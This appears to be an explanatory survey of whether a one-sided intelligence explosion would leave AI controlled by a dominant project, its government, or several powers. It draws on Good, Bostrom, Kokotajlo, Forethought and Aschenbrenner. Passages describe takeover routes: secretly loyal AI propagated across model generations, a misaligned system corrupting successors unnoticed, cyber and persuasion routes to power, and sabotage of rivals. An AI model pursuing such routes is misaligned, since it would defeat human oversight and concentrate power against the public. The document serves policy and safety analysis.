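# Who would control AI if one project's intelligence explosion pulled ahead: a dominant leader, a government, or several powers

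## The question, the possible outcomes and what they are compared with

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems do most of the work of improving AI, making progress much faster than it was under human researchers. The leading AI companies already hand a growing share of their research to their own systems, and one project might enter such a period well before anyone else. Final control over the resulting AI could then stay with that project, pass to its government, come under an agreement between states, or remain spread among rivals that keep up. Researchers disagree about which of these outcomes a one-sided intelligence explosion would make more likely, partly because they use the same words in different senses.

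### Good's argument

The idea goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he imagined a machine with the latent intelligence of a human baby. People would educate it, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and more economical machine. From then on he expected "explosive" progress, meaning far faster than any science had seen before. He guessed that this would happen in 1978.

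Later writers mostly quote the version in Good's 1965 paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of even the cleverest person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. He concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, he wrote, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Connolly, Althaus and Skipper quote this condition in full in *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*.

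The argument depends on repetition, which Good left implicit. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) spells it out: one AI system creates a second, the second creates a third, and each is better than the last at intellectual work, including AI research. This process is recursive self-improvement, though Ord uses the term more loosely, for anything from slight AI assistance to full automation. No single program has to rewrite its own code. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), the loop can run through people, AI agents, automated tests and computing infrastructure, so long as the improvements from one cycle add to the capacity for the next. Governments and suppliers therefore have some leverage over the process, because the staff, chips and buildings it uses belong to identifiable organizations in particular places.

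### From self-improvement to an explosion

Recursive self-improvement could also slow to a stop after a few generations. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a roadmap for the technical field, treats whether the gains compound as an open question. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use the term "intelligence explosion" only for an acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. In the loop they describe, better AI systems amount to a larger and faster research workforce, which produces still better systems. They focus on software because a developer can put an improved model to work on research almost at once, whereas new chips take years of manufacturing and construction.

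Four things slow the loop. Ideas get harder to find. Experiments need compute (the chips and running time that developers use to train and operate AI systems), and training needs data. Some tasks may be hard to automate. Some steps, such as training runs that last three months or more, are slow whoever performs them.

Economists measure the first of these frictions by the returns to software research, or r, which is the number of times AI software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Once AI does all the research, progress accelerates while r is above 1, continues at a constant rate if r is exactly 1, and slows if r is below 1. Chan and colleagues judge that an explosion is possible, on evidence they describe as preliminary and sometimes mixed. Critics such as the AI researcher François Chollet, whose position *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence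 Explosions* (2026) summarises, expect diminishing returns or more basic constraints to prevent it. The developer Anthropic takes a position between these. Its *When AI builds itself* reports that its model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the company's newly merged code in May 2026, but adds that full recursive self-improvement has not arrived and is not inevitable.

### What it means for one project to lead

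The leading project is the company, state programme or consortium with the most capable AI at the time, including systems it has not released. Unreleased systems count because developers use their best systems internally first. Chan and colleagues warn that a company could automate much of its research without outsiders noticing, so a public ranking of released models may point to the wrong leader.

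A lead is the time a follower needs to reach the leader's present capability. The capability gap is the difference in their abilities at one moment. The gap can grow while the lead stays the same. If a follower is three months behind at today's pace of progress, the gap is three months' worth of advances. If the leader has spent those three months advancing at ten times today's pace, the lead is still three months, but the gap is thirty months' worth of advances at today's pace. Ord gives this widening gap as one reason why recursive self-improvement would make a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

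Followers can shorten a lead without repeating all the research. They can get the leader's model itself by stealing or buying its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. They can also train their own model on the outputs of a stronger one, which is called distillation. A project that is ahead may also not be in control. It may have the best AI in the world and still take orders from a government, and it may be well ahead without holding a decisive strategic advantage, which is an advantage large enough to let it dominate all other actors if it chose to.

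### Two axes

Outcomes differ in the number of centres of power and in what kind of actor holds control. An outcome is unipolar if one actor has final control over the most powerful AI, and multipolar if control lies with several actors that can check one another. *AGI and World Government* (2026), a note from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, lists three candidates for building artificial general intelligence (AGI): a private company, a single government, or an international consortium of governments. AGI is roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Each of the three kinds of actor can be paired with a unipolar or a multipolar outcome, which gives six combinations.

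| | Held by companies | Held by states | Held by groups of states |
|---|---|---|---|
| One centre of power | A private developer outgrows every rival, and its own government cannot overrule it | An American national project gets so far ahead that no other country can check it | A consortium of democracies runs the only project at the frontier |
| Several centres of power | American and Chinese firms stay within reach of one another, and no government has the final say over them | Washington and Beijing each take over their leading developer, and the two projects remain rivals | Two blocs each run a joint project, one around the United States and one around China |

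There are also mixed cases, such as an American company facing a Chinese state programme. The case of two rival nationalised projects causes the most confusion because it is both nationalised and multipolar. Showing that governments will step in therefore doesn't establish whether power will end up in one place.

The number of AI projects can differ from the number of centres of power. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines a merger of all Western projects into one. The merger would reduce the number of centres within the West, but the world would stay multipolar if a Chinese project could still check the merged one. The note also points out that heavy government involvement need not mean a single project, since a state can work with several firms through defence contracts and public-private partnerships. However, private developers count as one centre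 if they must all obey the same president on every major decision.

The labels also don't show who decides inside each actor. A company's AI might answer to its chief executive or to its whole governance structure, and Forethought warns that a chief executive who controls the AI could outwit the board or start ignoring it. The same problem arises between a state's branches of government.

Published scenarios often vary only one of the axes. RAND, an American policy research institute, wrote eight scenarios for AGI and world power, and geopolitic.ro (2025) summarises three. In "The New '90s", centralised development strengthens the United States. In "Cold War 2", decentralised development strengthens its rivals, especially China. Neither description specifies whether companies or governments have the final say. In "The Corked Bottle", the world halts AGI development after a large-scale malfunction.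 This outcome doesn't fit in the table because nobody ends up with the AI in question.

### Nationalisation by degrees, and two ways of sharing power

Nationalisation means that a state takes ownership of a project or the final say over its decisions. In hard nationalisation, the state owns or seizes the project. In soft nationalisation, the project stays private while the state gains growing control through access, testing, contracts, security rules or release decisions. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* places both on one continuum, with seizure at its outer edge. The American executive order of June 2026 is near the other end, since developers may choose whether to give the government thirty days' access to a model before release. The article instead uses the term "state steering" for China, where the state can already direct compute, procurement and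 licensing.

At some point along this continuum, control passes from the company to the government, and ownership is a poor guide to where that happens. A better test is who prevails when the company wants to release a model, or refuse a military use, and the government wants the opposite. The 2026 disputes between Washington and AI companies were largely about that authority. A company that can still refuse the government belongs in the first column of the table. Otherwise the state has the final say, regardless of who owns the shares.

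Several states can share power over AI in two ways. In a balance of power, each side restrains the others with threats. Forethought gives the example of countries that obtain the leader's model weights by threatening war or threatening to cut off parts essential for making semiconductors. The states don't have to agree on any rules, and the restraint lasts only as long as the threats are credible. In a multilateral agreement, the parties accept terms and have some means of enforcing them. The agreement may create a multilateral project, which is a single AI project that several states own or govern jointly, or it may let each party keep its own project but limit what all of them do. Anthropic describes an arrangement of the second kind, a slowdown in which well-resourced developers in several countries stop under the same conditions and can verify that the others have stopped.

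An agreement can therefore fall in either row of the table. A joint project counts as one centre of power only if none of its members could carry on alone. If a member could leave with the weights and enough compute to use them, the project counts as several centres.

### More likely than what?

A claim that a one-sided intelligence explosion makes some outcome "more likely" needs a baseline. One useful baseline is a world with no intelligence explosion, where AI still improves, perhaps quickly, but the frictions keep progress from ever becoming radically faster than it was under human researchers. The other is a world in which several projects go through an intelligence explosion together. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of the subject, drew a related contrast between local and distributed intelligence explosions.

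A one-sided intelligence explosion differs from no explosion in both the speed of progress and its concentration in one project, but it differs from a shared explosion mainly in concentration. Comparing it with a shared explosion therefore better isolates the effect of concentration.

The answer can depend heavily on the baseline, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an American company begins an intelligence explosion alone, and the chance that the US government seizes it is 30 per cent. With no intelligence explosion, the chance might be 5 per cent, because no company's systems would matter enough to justify the trouble. If a Chinese project were going through its own explosion at the same time, fear of losing might raise the chance to 50 per cent. The one-sided explosion then makes hard nationalisation more likely than with no explosion but less likely than with two. The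 second result could reverse if, for instance, a government found one runaway company easier to seize than several.

### Likelihood, desirability and obedience

Much of the literature is about which outcome would be best, and readers can easily mistake its conclusions for forecasts. The Forethought note on Western projects treats desirability and likelihood separately. Its best guess is that centralisation would be bad on balance, and an appendix argues that centralisation is not inevitable. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* ranks such a project, with low confidence, as the most desirable of the feasible proposals, but this does not settle whether any government will adopt it.

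Good had already mixed the two questions in 1962. He thought there should eventually be only one of his machines, under the control of the United Nations, since several might come into conflict. He also predicted that if America and Russia built the first two, the machines would presumably meet and decide to connect themselves into one. In his prediction, the two governments have no part in that decision.

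Whether AI obeys its developers is a separate question from who controls it. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) distinguish a takeover by misaligned AI from a takeover by the people who control superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. Alignment, the work of making AI pursue the goals its developers intend, can prevent the first and still leave the second possible, because an obedient system adds to the power of whoever commands it, whether or not they should be in command.

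The four main views about who would control AI all assume that somebody can. If nobody can, the columns of the table don't apply, because whichever company, president or consortium owned the system would not be directing it. Chan and colleagues describe one way this could happen, in which a misaligned system corrupts the development of its successors while humans, by then barely involved in the research, lack the expertise to notice. The number of projects would still matter, because more projects would mean more chances for one of them to lose control, but perhaps also more systems that could help contain the one that escaped.

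Assuming that control is possible, there are four views about who would have it. The first is that the leading project's head start would grow into a capability gap so wide that the project could dominate everyone else. The second is that the leader's own government would take control, either by seizing the project or gradually, because no capable state would leave such power in private hands. The third is that the lead would not last, because other projects would keep up by copying and spending, and frictions would slow the leader. The fourth is that foreign rivals and allies would force the leader to share control, since they can threaten it or withhold things it needs.

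## The view that the leader would come to dominate

The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the best-known argument that a head start could lead to dominance in *Superintelligence* (2014). Later writers have extended it to cases where progress is slower and to small groups inside the leading project.

### From a fast takeoff to a singleton

Bostrom compares the length of the "takeoff", the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, with the usual gap between competing projects. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to his book, lists his three cases as a slow takeoff lasting decades or centuries, a moderate one lasting months or years, and a fast one lasting minutes, hours or days. Competing projects in a major technology are often months or a few years apart, so several would go through a slow takeoff together, but the leader would finish a fast one before the second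 project began its own.

The moderate case is less clear, but Bostrom thinks the leader could well win there too, because of what he calls the crossover, the point at which the AI's own work starts to account for most of its improvement. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, points out that before the crossover most of the improvement comes from the rest of the world, so the rest of the world must be improving at a similar pace. After it, the leader's progress comes mainly from its own AI, and competitors don't automatically share in it.

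The leader would then have a decisive strategic advantage, which Bostrom defines as an advantage large enough to achieve complete world domination. The reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that dominating the world can be much harder than destroying it, because the leader may have to be safe from present and future attacks. A nuclear-armed country doesn't meet that standard if its rivals can retaliate.

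An actor that fully uses such an advantage creates a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control such matters as taxation and territory. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a machine, so the term does not specify who would hold power. Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that a singleton will eventually form, but a breakthrough in AI is only one of the routes he considers.

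The holder of a decisive advantage can also decline to use it. The United States had a nuclear monopoly after 1945 and did not attack the Soviet Union. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* recalls that the mathematician John von Neumann wanted to strike in 1947. Readers in Grace's discussion disagreed about whether the monopoly was decisive, since the Soviet Union had just survived losing much of its territory, army and industry. Drawing on Bostrom's point about risk aversion, one reader argued that a government facing an equal chance of hegemony or ruin would probably hold back, but an AI without that caution, or without moral limits, might take the risk.

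### Yudkowsky's local explosion

Yudkowsky had defended a more extreme version in late 2008, in a long debate with the economist Robin Hanson on the blog Overcoming Bias. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) collects the essays. Yudkowsky expected a "fast, local" increase in capability, where "fast" meant weeks or hours. Hanson expected improvements to come from many contributors and to spread among them.

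Yudkowsky modeled an intelligence explosion on a nuclear chain reaction, according to *Why AI may not foom*. A splitting uranium atom releases neutrons, which can split other atoms. If each split causes slightly less than one further split on average, the reaction dies out; if slightly more than one, it grows exponentially. Similarly, a small change in how many further improvements each improvement makes possible could determine whether a project stalls or explodes. In *Hard Takeoff*, an essay from the debate, he expected a sharp jump once an AI could do AI theory as human researchers do.

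Under this model, one project might cross the threshold alone, and the number of centres of power depends heavily on the speed of takeoff. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* says that in a slow takeoff, ordinary political and economic competition would settle most of the outcome, and nobody in particular would be in control.

Yudkowsky's timescale now looks less plausible than his mechanism. He pictured an AI that rewrites its own source code. A commenter on *Hard Takeoff* suspected that the code would be fairly small and that the "mind" would come from a learning process, which is much closer to how developers build AI today. Learning takes compute and time, and if a training run takes three months, an explosion within hours is unlikely. The leader could still come to dominate after a slower explosion if a lead of months is enough.

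### Kokotajlo's argument from slower progress

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later led the AI 2027 scenario project, argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) that a leader could come to dominate even in a soft, or gradual, takeoff. He considered a takeoff resembling the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. During and after the Industrial Revolution, he argued, a technological lead of 30 years was plausibly enough to dominate. If the necessary lead shrinks in proportion to the speedup, 0.3 to 3 years would be enough. Companies often have leads of that size today.

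He later found a serious mistake in the argument and explained it in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He had assumed that the leader could keep its lead for several years. But if everyone innovates ten times faster, a three-year lead requires ten times as many secret ideas. In his toy model, each project discovers ideas at a rate proportional to the number it can already use. If all projects keep their discoveries secret, the leader's lead, measured in time, stays fixed. If the leader finds only 10 per cent of its new ideas itself and takes the rest from public research, its lead shrinks sharply, because the same public research speeds up everyone else.

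The correction weakens the argument for dominance more in a takeoff spread across the whole economy than in a one-sided intelligence explosion, where the leader makes most of its discoveries itself. Kokotajlo still thought that a corporation with 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a multi-year takeoff would probably gain a decisive advantage. When a reader asked whether dominance depends on the capability gap, which the model measures in ideas, rather than on the lead in time, Kokotajlo conceded that it might. If so, a leader could become dominant even if its lead in time didn't grow.

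### How an AI project could become a world government

In *AGI and World Government*, Forethought lays out the steps from the first AGI to political control. The project must first decide what instructions its AI will follow, usually in a constitution or model specification, which describes how the AI should behave. The document will be unclear in places, and someone must be able to amend it. The obvious choice is the project's governing board. If developers can align AI at all, the board then has final control over the project's AI systems and any systems they go on to build.

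A large enough intelligence explosion would next turn AGI into superintelligence. The project might then automate more than 99 per cent of the economy, raise an army quickly, disarm other military powers without bloodshed, or stop anyone else from building superintelligence. Unless others checked it quickly, the project would at some point determine what happened next in the world. It could choose whether to give that power away, for example by publishing its models or handing the weights to political leaders.

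How likely this is depends on the speed, duration and concentration of the explosion. Faster progress gives others less time to react. The longer rapid progress lasts, the further the project's AI gets ahead of theirs. Concentration is how little outside help the project needs during the explosion. A project that needs new chips from a foreign manufacturer every few months depends on that manufacturer's continued cooperation, while one that improves its software on chips it already owns can act alone. Forethought gives no probability for the whole sequence and says only that the evidence can't rule out an explosion that is very fast, very sustained and very concentrated.

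Whether the leader would come to dominate also depends on whether it is a private company, a single government or a consortium of governments. Forethought considers a company the least likely of the three to become a de facto world government, because its own state starts with far more military and police power, can monitor it, and can take it over once the danger is clear. A single government doesn't have that problem, though other countries can threaten it. A consortium is harder to threaten because it has more military power, leaves fewer potential adversaries outside and could include the whole semiconductor supply chain. The argument that one project would dominate is therefore weakest for companies, which now lead, and gets stronger as more states join.

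### Routes from capability to power

Superintelligence in a data centre has to act on the world before it gives anyone power over others. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) start with the labour it could supply. They calculate that if AI becomes as efficient as the human brain per unit of computation, the largest AI company could run between one million and ten billion copies by 2030. Working around the clock, those copies would match 5 million to 50 billion people. About 20 million people work in research and development worldwide, so the project's workforce would be equivalent to between a quarter of that number and 2,500 times as many. The argument that the leader would come to dominate depends on the upper part of this range, which they find more plausible.

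Cyber operations are probably the quickest way to use this labour, because they require no factories. A project far ahead in hacking could find weaknesses in many systems at once. If a country had automated much of its army, and its weapons shared software, an attacker might disable some of them and take command of others. But cyber abilities can spread. The essay *Mythos and AI enabled coups*, about Anthropic's model Mythos, predicts that competitors, and eventually open models, will gain comparable abilities. The attacker's advantage would then last only until others caught up or repaired the weaknesses.

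Weapons research takes longer but could have larger effects. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects superintelligence about a year after AGI. According to *Summary of Situational Awareness*, he thinks it would give a decisive military advantage by accelerating every field of science and technology. *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* discusses possibilities including drone swarms and electromagnetic pulse weapons that destroy electronics.

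Persuasion might make force unnecessary. An AI could plan campaigns, write propaganda and find gaps in constitutional safeguards. When Kokotajlo imagines a corporation prevailing, he has it take over the American government through lobbying, activism and "some skullduggery" rather than force. The evidence for much stronger forms of persuasion is thin. Davidson and colleagues leave "super-persuasion" out of their main analysis and make no claim about its plausibility.

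Finally, the leader could hold its rivals back. It could buy up advanced chips, lobby for rules that restrict competitors, or sabotage their training runs. With enough skill, it might make a competitor's models secretly work for it. All the other routes take time, and these measures would give the leader more of it.

### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A country could also become dominant without attacking anyone, a possibility Tom Davidson examines in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). Two economies growing exponentially at the same rate keep the same relative size. AGI could change this by letting countries use their output to build AI systems and robots, whose labour then produces more output. Growth would become superexponential, meaning that the growth rate itself keeps rising.

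Davidson illustrates this with the equation Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is a country's initial output, t is time and k is a constant. The growth rate equals k times current output, so larger economies grow faster. If two countries start with outputs of 2 and 1, and k is 0.01 per year, the first is six times as large as the second after 40 years and about fifty times as large after 49. The equation can't hold indefinitely, because the first country's output would become infinite in year 50, but it shows how an initial lead could grow. Most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth significantly, as Davidson acknowledges, and without that acceleration the argument fails.

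A country also needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow everyone else, because the other countries could form a trading bloc and outgrow it. The United States produces about 25 per cent, but Davidson thinks it could pass half. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he puts the American share after a similar rise at about 70 per cent. (An eightfold increase in the ratio of American output to everyone else's, from 1:3 to 8:3, gives 73 per cent.) The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

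No country makes everything it needs, and semiconductor production depends on firms in many countries. Davidson considers a sudden end to trade that cuts every country's output to a third of its previous level. A country with more than half of world output would still have more than half afterwards, and if its economy could double at least once a year, it would soon make up the loss. It might also threaten to end trade in order to get terms that preserve its lead.

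Davidson finds technological diffusion the most convincing objection. Followers can copy what the leader had to discover, and they can take apart any chip or robot they manage to buy. The leader's own companies would also want to sell abroad, because most of the world's workers and factories are there. In Davidson's example, American AI shows German workers how to make better robots in existing German factories, and Germany then has those robots.

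A commenter on the forum version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* replies that leaks would largely stop once AI systems did all the research, because no human would know the important secrets and no human spy could join the staff. This is a good answer for algorithms, but not for robots in someone else's factory.

Davidson concludes that a leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world only through a large, well-coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading. He thinks the United States and its allies are the most likely to attempt this, by extending today's export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries. Another candidate is a small group that has seized power in the United States and can overrule its companies. Competing private firms would mostly work against the effort, so this route makes control by states more likely.

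Space might make such a lead permanent. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth, and a country that used a temporary lead to claim the rest would stay dominant after others had caught up in technology. But if each country could claim only a share proportional to its economy, expansion into space would preserve the leader's position without improving it.

### Control by a few people inside the project

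Even when a company or state controls the leading project, a handful of its members may control the AI. Rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. Davidson and colleagues argue that AI could remove this check in three ways. Leaders could replace people with AI systems that are openly loyal to them. They could give AI systems secret loyalties, so that a system appears to serve an institution while working for someone else. Or they could keep the most powerful systems to themselves.

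Secret loyalties could spread from one generation of AI to the next. A chief executive who has replaced human researchers with obedient AI could order it to make its successor secretly loyal to him, and that successor would do the same to the one after it. The army might eventually buy one of these secretly loyal systems. An intelligence explosion makes this easier, since fewer people take part in the research and outside auditors may have much weaker AI than the project they inspect.

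The authors think a coup is considerably more likely if one project is far ahead, but they don't rule one out if several are level. A coup in the leading country could also affect other countries, because whoever seized the state would inherit its advantage over them. Even a market with five competitors could leave power highly concentrated. In *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*, his interview with Rodriguez (2025), Kokotajlo says that if one to five companies each run a million copies of one to three top models, about ten minds "get to decide almost everything".

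Access rules, independent audits and the use of several military suppliers would all make a coup harder, and Davidson and colleagues believe such measures could reduce the risk to very low levels. They therefore identify a danger of one-sided progress, but give less reason to expect that one person will end up dominant.

### From better AI to physical power

The argument is weakest at the step from research to physical power. An AI can improve its software within a data centre, but armies and industries need factories, machines, raw materials and electricity, most of which belong to other people.

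In the discussion under Grace's post, the researcher Paul Christiano argued that a team with a billion-dollar budget would produce only a modest fraction of world output even if it became 10,000 times as productive. At 1,000 times, it would be smaller than the world's militaries. He also thought that others would be more likely to confiscate such a firm's assets than to lose their own to it. Leading projects have since become much larger. One with a budget of 100 billion dollars a year would reach ten trillion dollars with a hundredfold increase in productivity, while Christiano's team would need a 10,000-fold increase.

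Tom Davidson's calculation for Forethought shows that a leader's ability to dominate depends heavily on how fast it can build physical capital. The world has about $400 trillion worth of productive physical capital. If a company with a monopoly on frontier AI had acquired $1 trillion worth and had nine months before a competitor caught up, overtaking the rest of the world in that time would require its capital to double every month, reaching $512 trillion. Davidson had estimated a doubling time of about a year soon after AGI. At that rate, the company would have less than $2 trillion after nine months and would need almost nine years to overtake the rest of the world. He later judged the scenario more plausible because the relevant starting point is the far more capable AI that exists after a software intelligence explosion, but he still considers it unlikely for a company.

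Supporters of the view reply that the leader could direct people and machines that already exist. This would save construction time, but it would also give factory owners access to new technology and some bargaining power. A project that built everything itself could keep its secrets, but it would start more slowly, and its construction would be hard to hide from satellites and electricity suppliers.

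The leader might also need much less than half of the world's industry. In the same discussion, one reader cited Cortés and Pizarro, who each conquered an empire with a few hundred Spaniards. Others objected that the conquests had depended heavily on disease and large numbers of local allies. Kokotajlo answered that an AI could find allies too, and might gain power by advising one side in a human war. Davidson and colleagues also cite coups that succeeded with 60 soldiers in Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967 and ten in Ghana in 1981. But those soldiers had to take one capital while the rest of the army stood aside, and ruling other countries against their will would require far more force.

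Nuclear weapons are a harder obstacle, because a country can deter the leader without matching its AI. To remove that threat by force, the leader would have to find or disable nearly every missile, including those on submarines, before anyone could launch. A missile defence that stopped 95 per cent of a thousand warheads would still let fifty through. Forethought lists disarming other powers without bloodshed among the things superintelligence might achieve, but it calls the whole list speculative, and nobody has shown how such disarmament could be done.

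The leader could get around nuclear deterrence through economic growth. A government can credibly threaten nuclear war over an invasion, but the threat is much less credible if its only complaint is that a foreign economy is growing too fast. The leader could therefore leave its rivals' nuclear arsenals alone and grow richer until it could afford defences that no other country could overcome. This strategy takes years rather than weeks, and during that time the leader would have to keep its technology from spreading and avoid giving any nuclear power a reason to act early.

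## The view that the government would take control

People who expect nationalisation start from the idea that a runaway AI project's own government could send the police to restrain it, while foreign powers might need nuclear threats. A company approaching superintelligence would still rely on its government for building permits, staff visas and protection against foreign spies, and the government would have good reason to use this leverage while it lasted.

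### Why a lone leader would attract the state

An intelligence explosion would give the government a stronger motive to take control. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence will at first be the most powerful military weapon, and that democracies have already decided that governments should control the military. He thinks the head of a private AI company could plausibly gain the power to overthrow the US government once automation meant the company no longer needed its staff's cooperation. Officials who believed this would see a threat to the state itself and would give much less weight to the usual objections to seizing private property.

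A single leader is also easier for a government to take over than a group of equals. If five American companies are equally advanced and the government takes over one, researchers and customers can move to the other four. If one company is far ahead, officials have one board to replace, one set of weights to guard and a limited number of data centres to occupy. The lead also gives officials room for mistakes. In the earlier example, a project's three-month lead amounts to thirty months of advances at today's pace. If a takeover stopped that project's progress completely, its followers would need thirty months to catch up at today's pace, or three months at ten times that pace.

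But a company without equals also has more bargaining power. In *AI nationalism, Europe included* (2026), a post on the blog Marginal Revolution, the economist Tyler Cowen argues that France might produce one successful frontier company, Mistral, but is unlikely to produce three, so Mistral would have a lot of leverage over French politics. The more a state needs the goodwill of such a company's staff, the harder the company is to seize.

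The one recent case is hard to interpret. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners' access to its most powerful models (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). *Concerning macrostrategic implications of Fable 5 export* argues that the government singled out Anthropic just as the company pulled clearly ahead. But Anthropic had also publicised its model's hacking abilities and quarrelled with the Pentagon, so its lead may not have been the reason.

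Some pressure for public ownership has nothing to do with an intelligence explosion. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) proposes turning both companies into government agencies if they fail commercially. A government takeover is therefore possible without an explosion, but an explosion would make it more likely, mainly by adding urgency and national security fears.

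### Aschenbrenner's forecast

Aschenbrenner predicted that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expected increasingly capable systems to change opinion gradually, until scientists, executives and officials agreed that superintelligence was close. Opinion might change faster after a frightening demonstration, such as AI helping a novice make a biological weapon, or after the discovery that Chinese spies had infiltrated the laboratories. A few hundred researchers would then move to a secure site, Congress would approve trillions of dollars for chips and power, and the leading companies would merge more or less voluntarily.

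In his timetable, the intelligence explosion gets going only in 2028 or 2029, after the project has started, so the expectation of an explosion is enough to bring in the government. He compares this sudden change to the spring of 2020, when American officials went from playing down Covid to shutting down the country within weeks, and Congress appropriated more than a tenth of GDP.

He argues that private companies could not do the job alone. If stealing model weights became the top priority of Chinese intelligence, a company probably couldn't protect them without government vetting, monitoring and physical security. A leader might also want to spend part of its lead on safety work, which is risky unless its competitors hold back too, and he doubts that companies under commercial pressure would agree to such restraint on their own. The intelligence explosion would also require quick decisions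 on ambiguous evidence, and he thinks only a government has a legitimate chain of command for making them.

The government need not literally own the project. Aschenbrenner compares the arrangement to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, and suggests a joint venture between cloud providers, AI companies and the government. Private firms make components for nuclear weapons but are never allowed to possess a finished one, so his project would be unusually private by comparison.

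Putting the government in charge would not by itself solve the security problem. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) found that the United States relies on Chinese manufacturers for key data-centre components, many of which an adversary could compromise. This vulnerability needs fixing with or without a national project. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), which draws on interviews with specialists, warns that a careless central project could damage national security more than the status quo does. It also reports that experts disagree about how likely centralisation is.

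Aschenbrenner's deadline has not yet passed. In June 2026 The Cairo Review judged that the United States was not close to formal nationalisation, although it expected the companies to operate more and more like regulated strategic infrastructure. His forecast of "some form of government AGI project" is loose enough that close contracting with the companies might satisfy it. That makes the forecast more likely to come true but less informative about who would be in charge.

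### The atomic bomb or electricity

The main precedent for Aschenbrenner's forecast is the Manhattan Project. The physicist Leo Szilard saw early that an atomic bomb was possible, but others mocked or ignored his appeals for secrecy. After Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt in 1939, the government formed a committee, which gave Enrico Fermi only $6,000 for his research, about $135,000 in today's money. The British government concluded in March 1941 that a bomb was inevitable, but the American committee ignored the British report for months, and the full effort began only in December. Aschenbrenner expects the government to get involved in AI the same way, late and clumsily but with enormous resources.

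Governments don't always take control of technologies their militaries depend on. Every tank and missile depends on electricity, as do the factories that make them, yet no government launched a secret project to control it. Steel, explosives and computing also have military uses, and armies mostly buy them like other customers. States instead keep secret the last few steps of turning these inputs into weapons. A rival with electricity and jet engines still can't build a B-2 bomber without the blueprints and the right engineers. If AI is a general input of this kind, a government can protect its own data, tools and plans and leave the AI laboratories alone. Nuclear weapons would then be a poor guide to how governments would treat AI, because the state oversees an unusually large share of their supply chain.

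The disagreement is largely about which step a rival would find hard to reproduce. The hard step for the bomb was enriching uranium, while for AI it is probably gathering the chips and training the model. Anyone who steals the model's weights can skip both, so a government that wants to keep AI from its rivals has to protect the general-purpose model as well as its military applications.

The comparison with electricity fitted early language models better, because they needed a lot of extra software to do useful work. GPT-4 alone solved about 2 per cent of the tasks in one software-engineering test, while the AI agent Devin solved 14 to 23 per cent. Later models are closer to being useful weapons without anything added. The Cairo Review cites reports that the US National Security Agency was using Anthropic's Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks, although Anthropic had also placed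 engineers at the agency to help. The comparison fits a one-sided intelligence explosion worst, because the leader's model would be producing its own successors, which electricity can't do, and whoever held the weights could continue the process.

### Control without ownership

Supporters of the soft-nationalisation thesis argue that a government can get most of what it wants without owning anything. They expect Washington to tighten control gradually as security concerns grow, and to take full ownership only as a last resort. By 2024 frontier AI already involved more than $1 trillion of private funding and tens of thousands of people, whereas the Manhattan Project had no comparable industry to absorb. Several laboratories are also closely integrated with companies such as Google and Meta, so seizing them would disrupt much larger businesses. Seizing them could also end the competition that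 many American policymakers credit for their country's lead.

The measures available range from mild to severe, and the United States has used many of them in other industries.

| What the government controls | Mild form | Severe form | American precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Monitoring of usage and incidents | Officials permanently stationed in the company | Resident inspectors at nuclear plants |
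| Management | Advisory positions | Government appoints the executives | Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, 2008 |
| Development | Reports on large training runs | Ban on runs above a set size | Moratorium on research that makes viruses more dangerous |
| Compute | Register of chips and clusters | State ownership of the main clusters | Export controls on advanced chips |
| Staff | Security clearances | Compulsory state employment | Travel restrictions on Manhattan Project scientists |
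| Research | Classification of some results | State ownership of the intellectual property | Export controls on cryptography |
| Shares | Stake of 10 to 25 per cent | Purchase of the whole company | General Motors, 2009; Conrail, 1976 |

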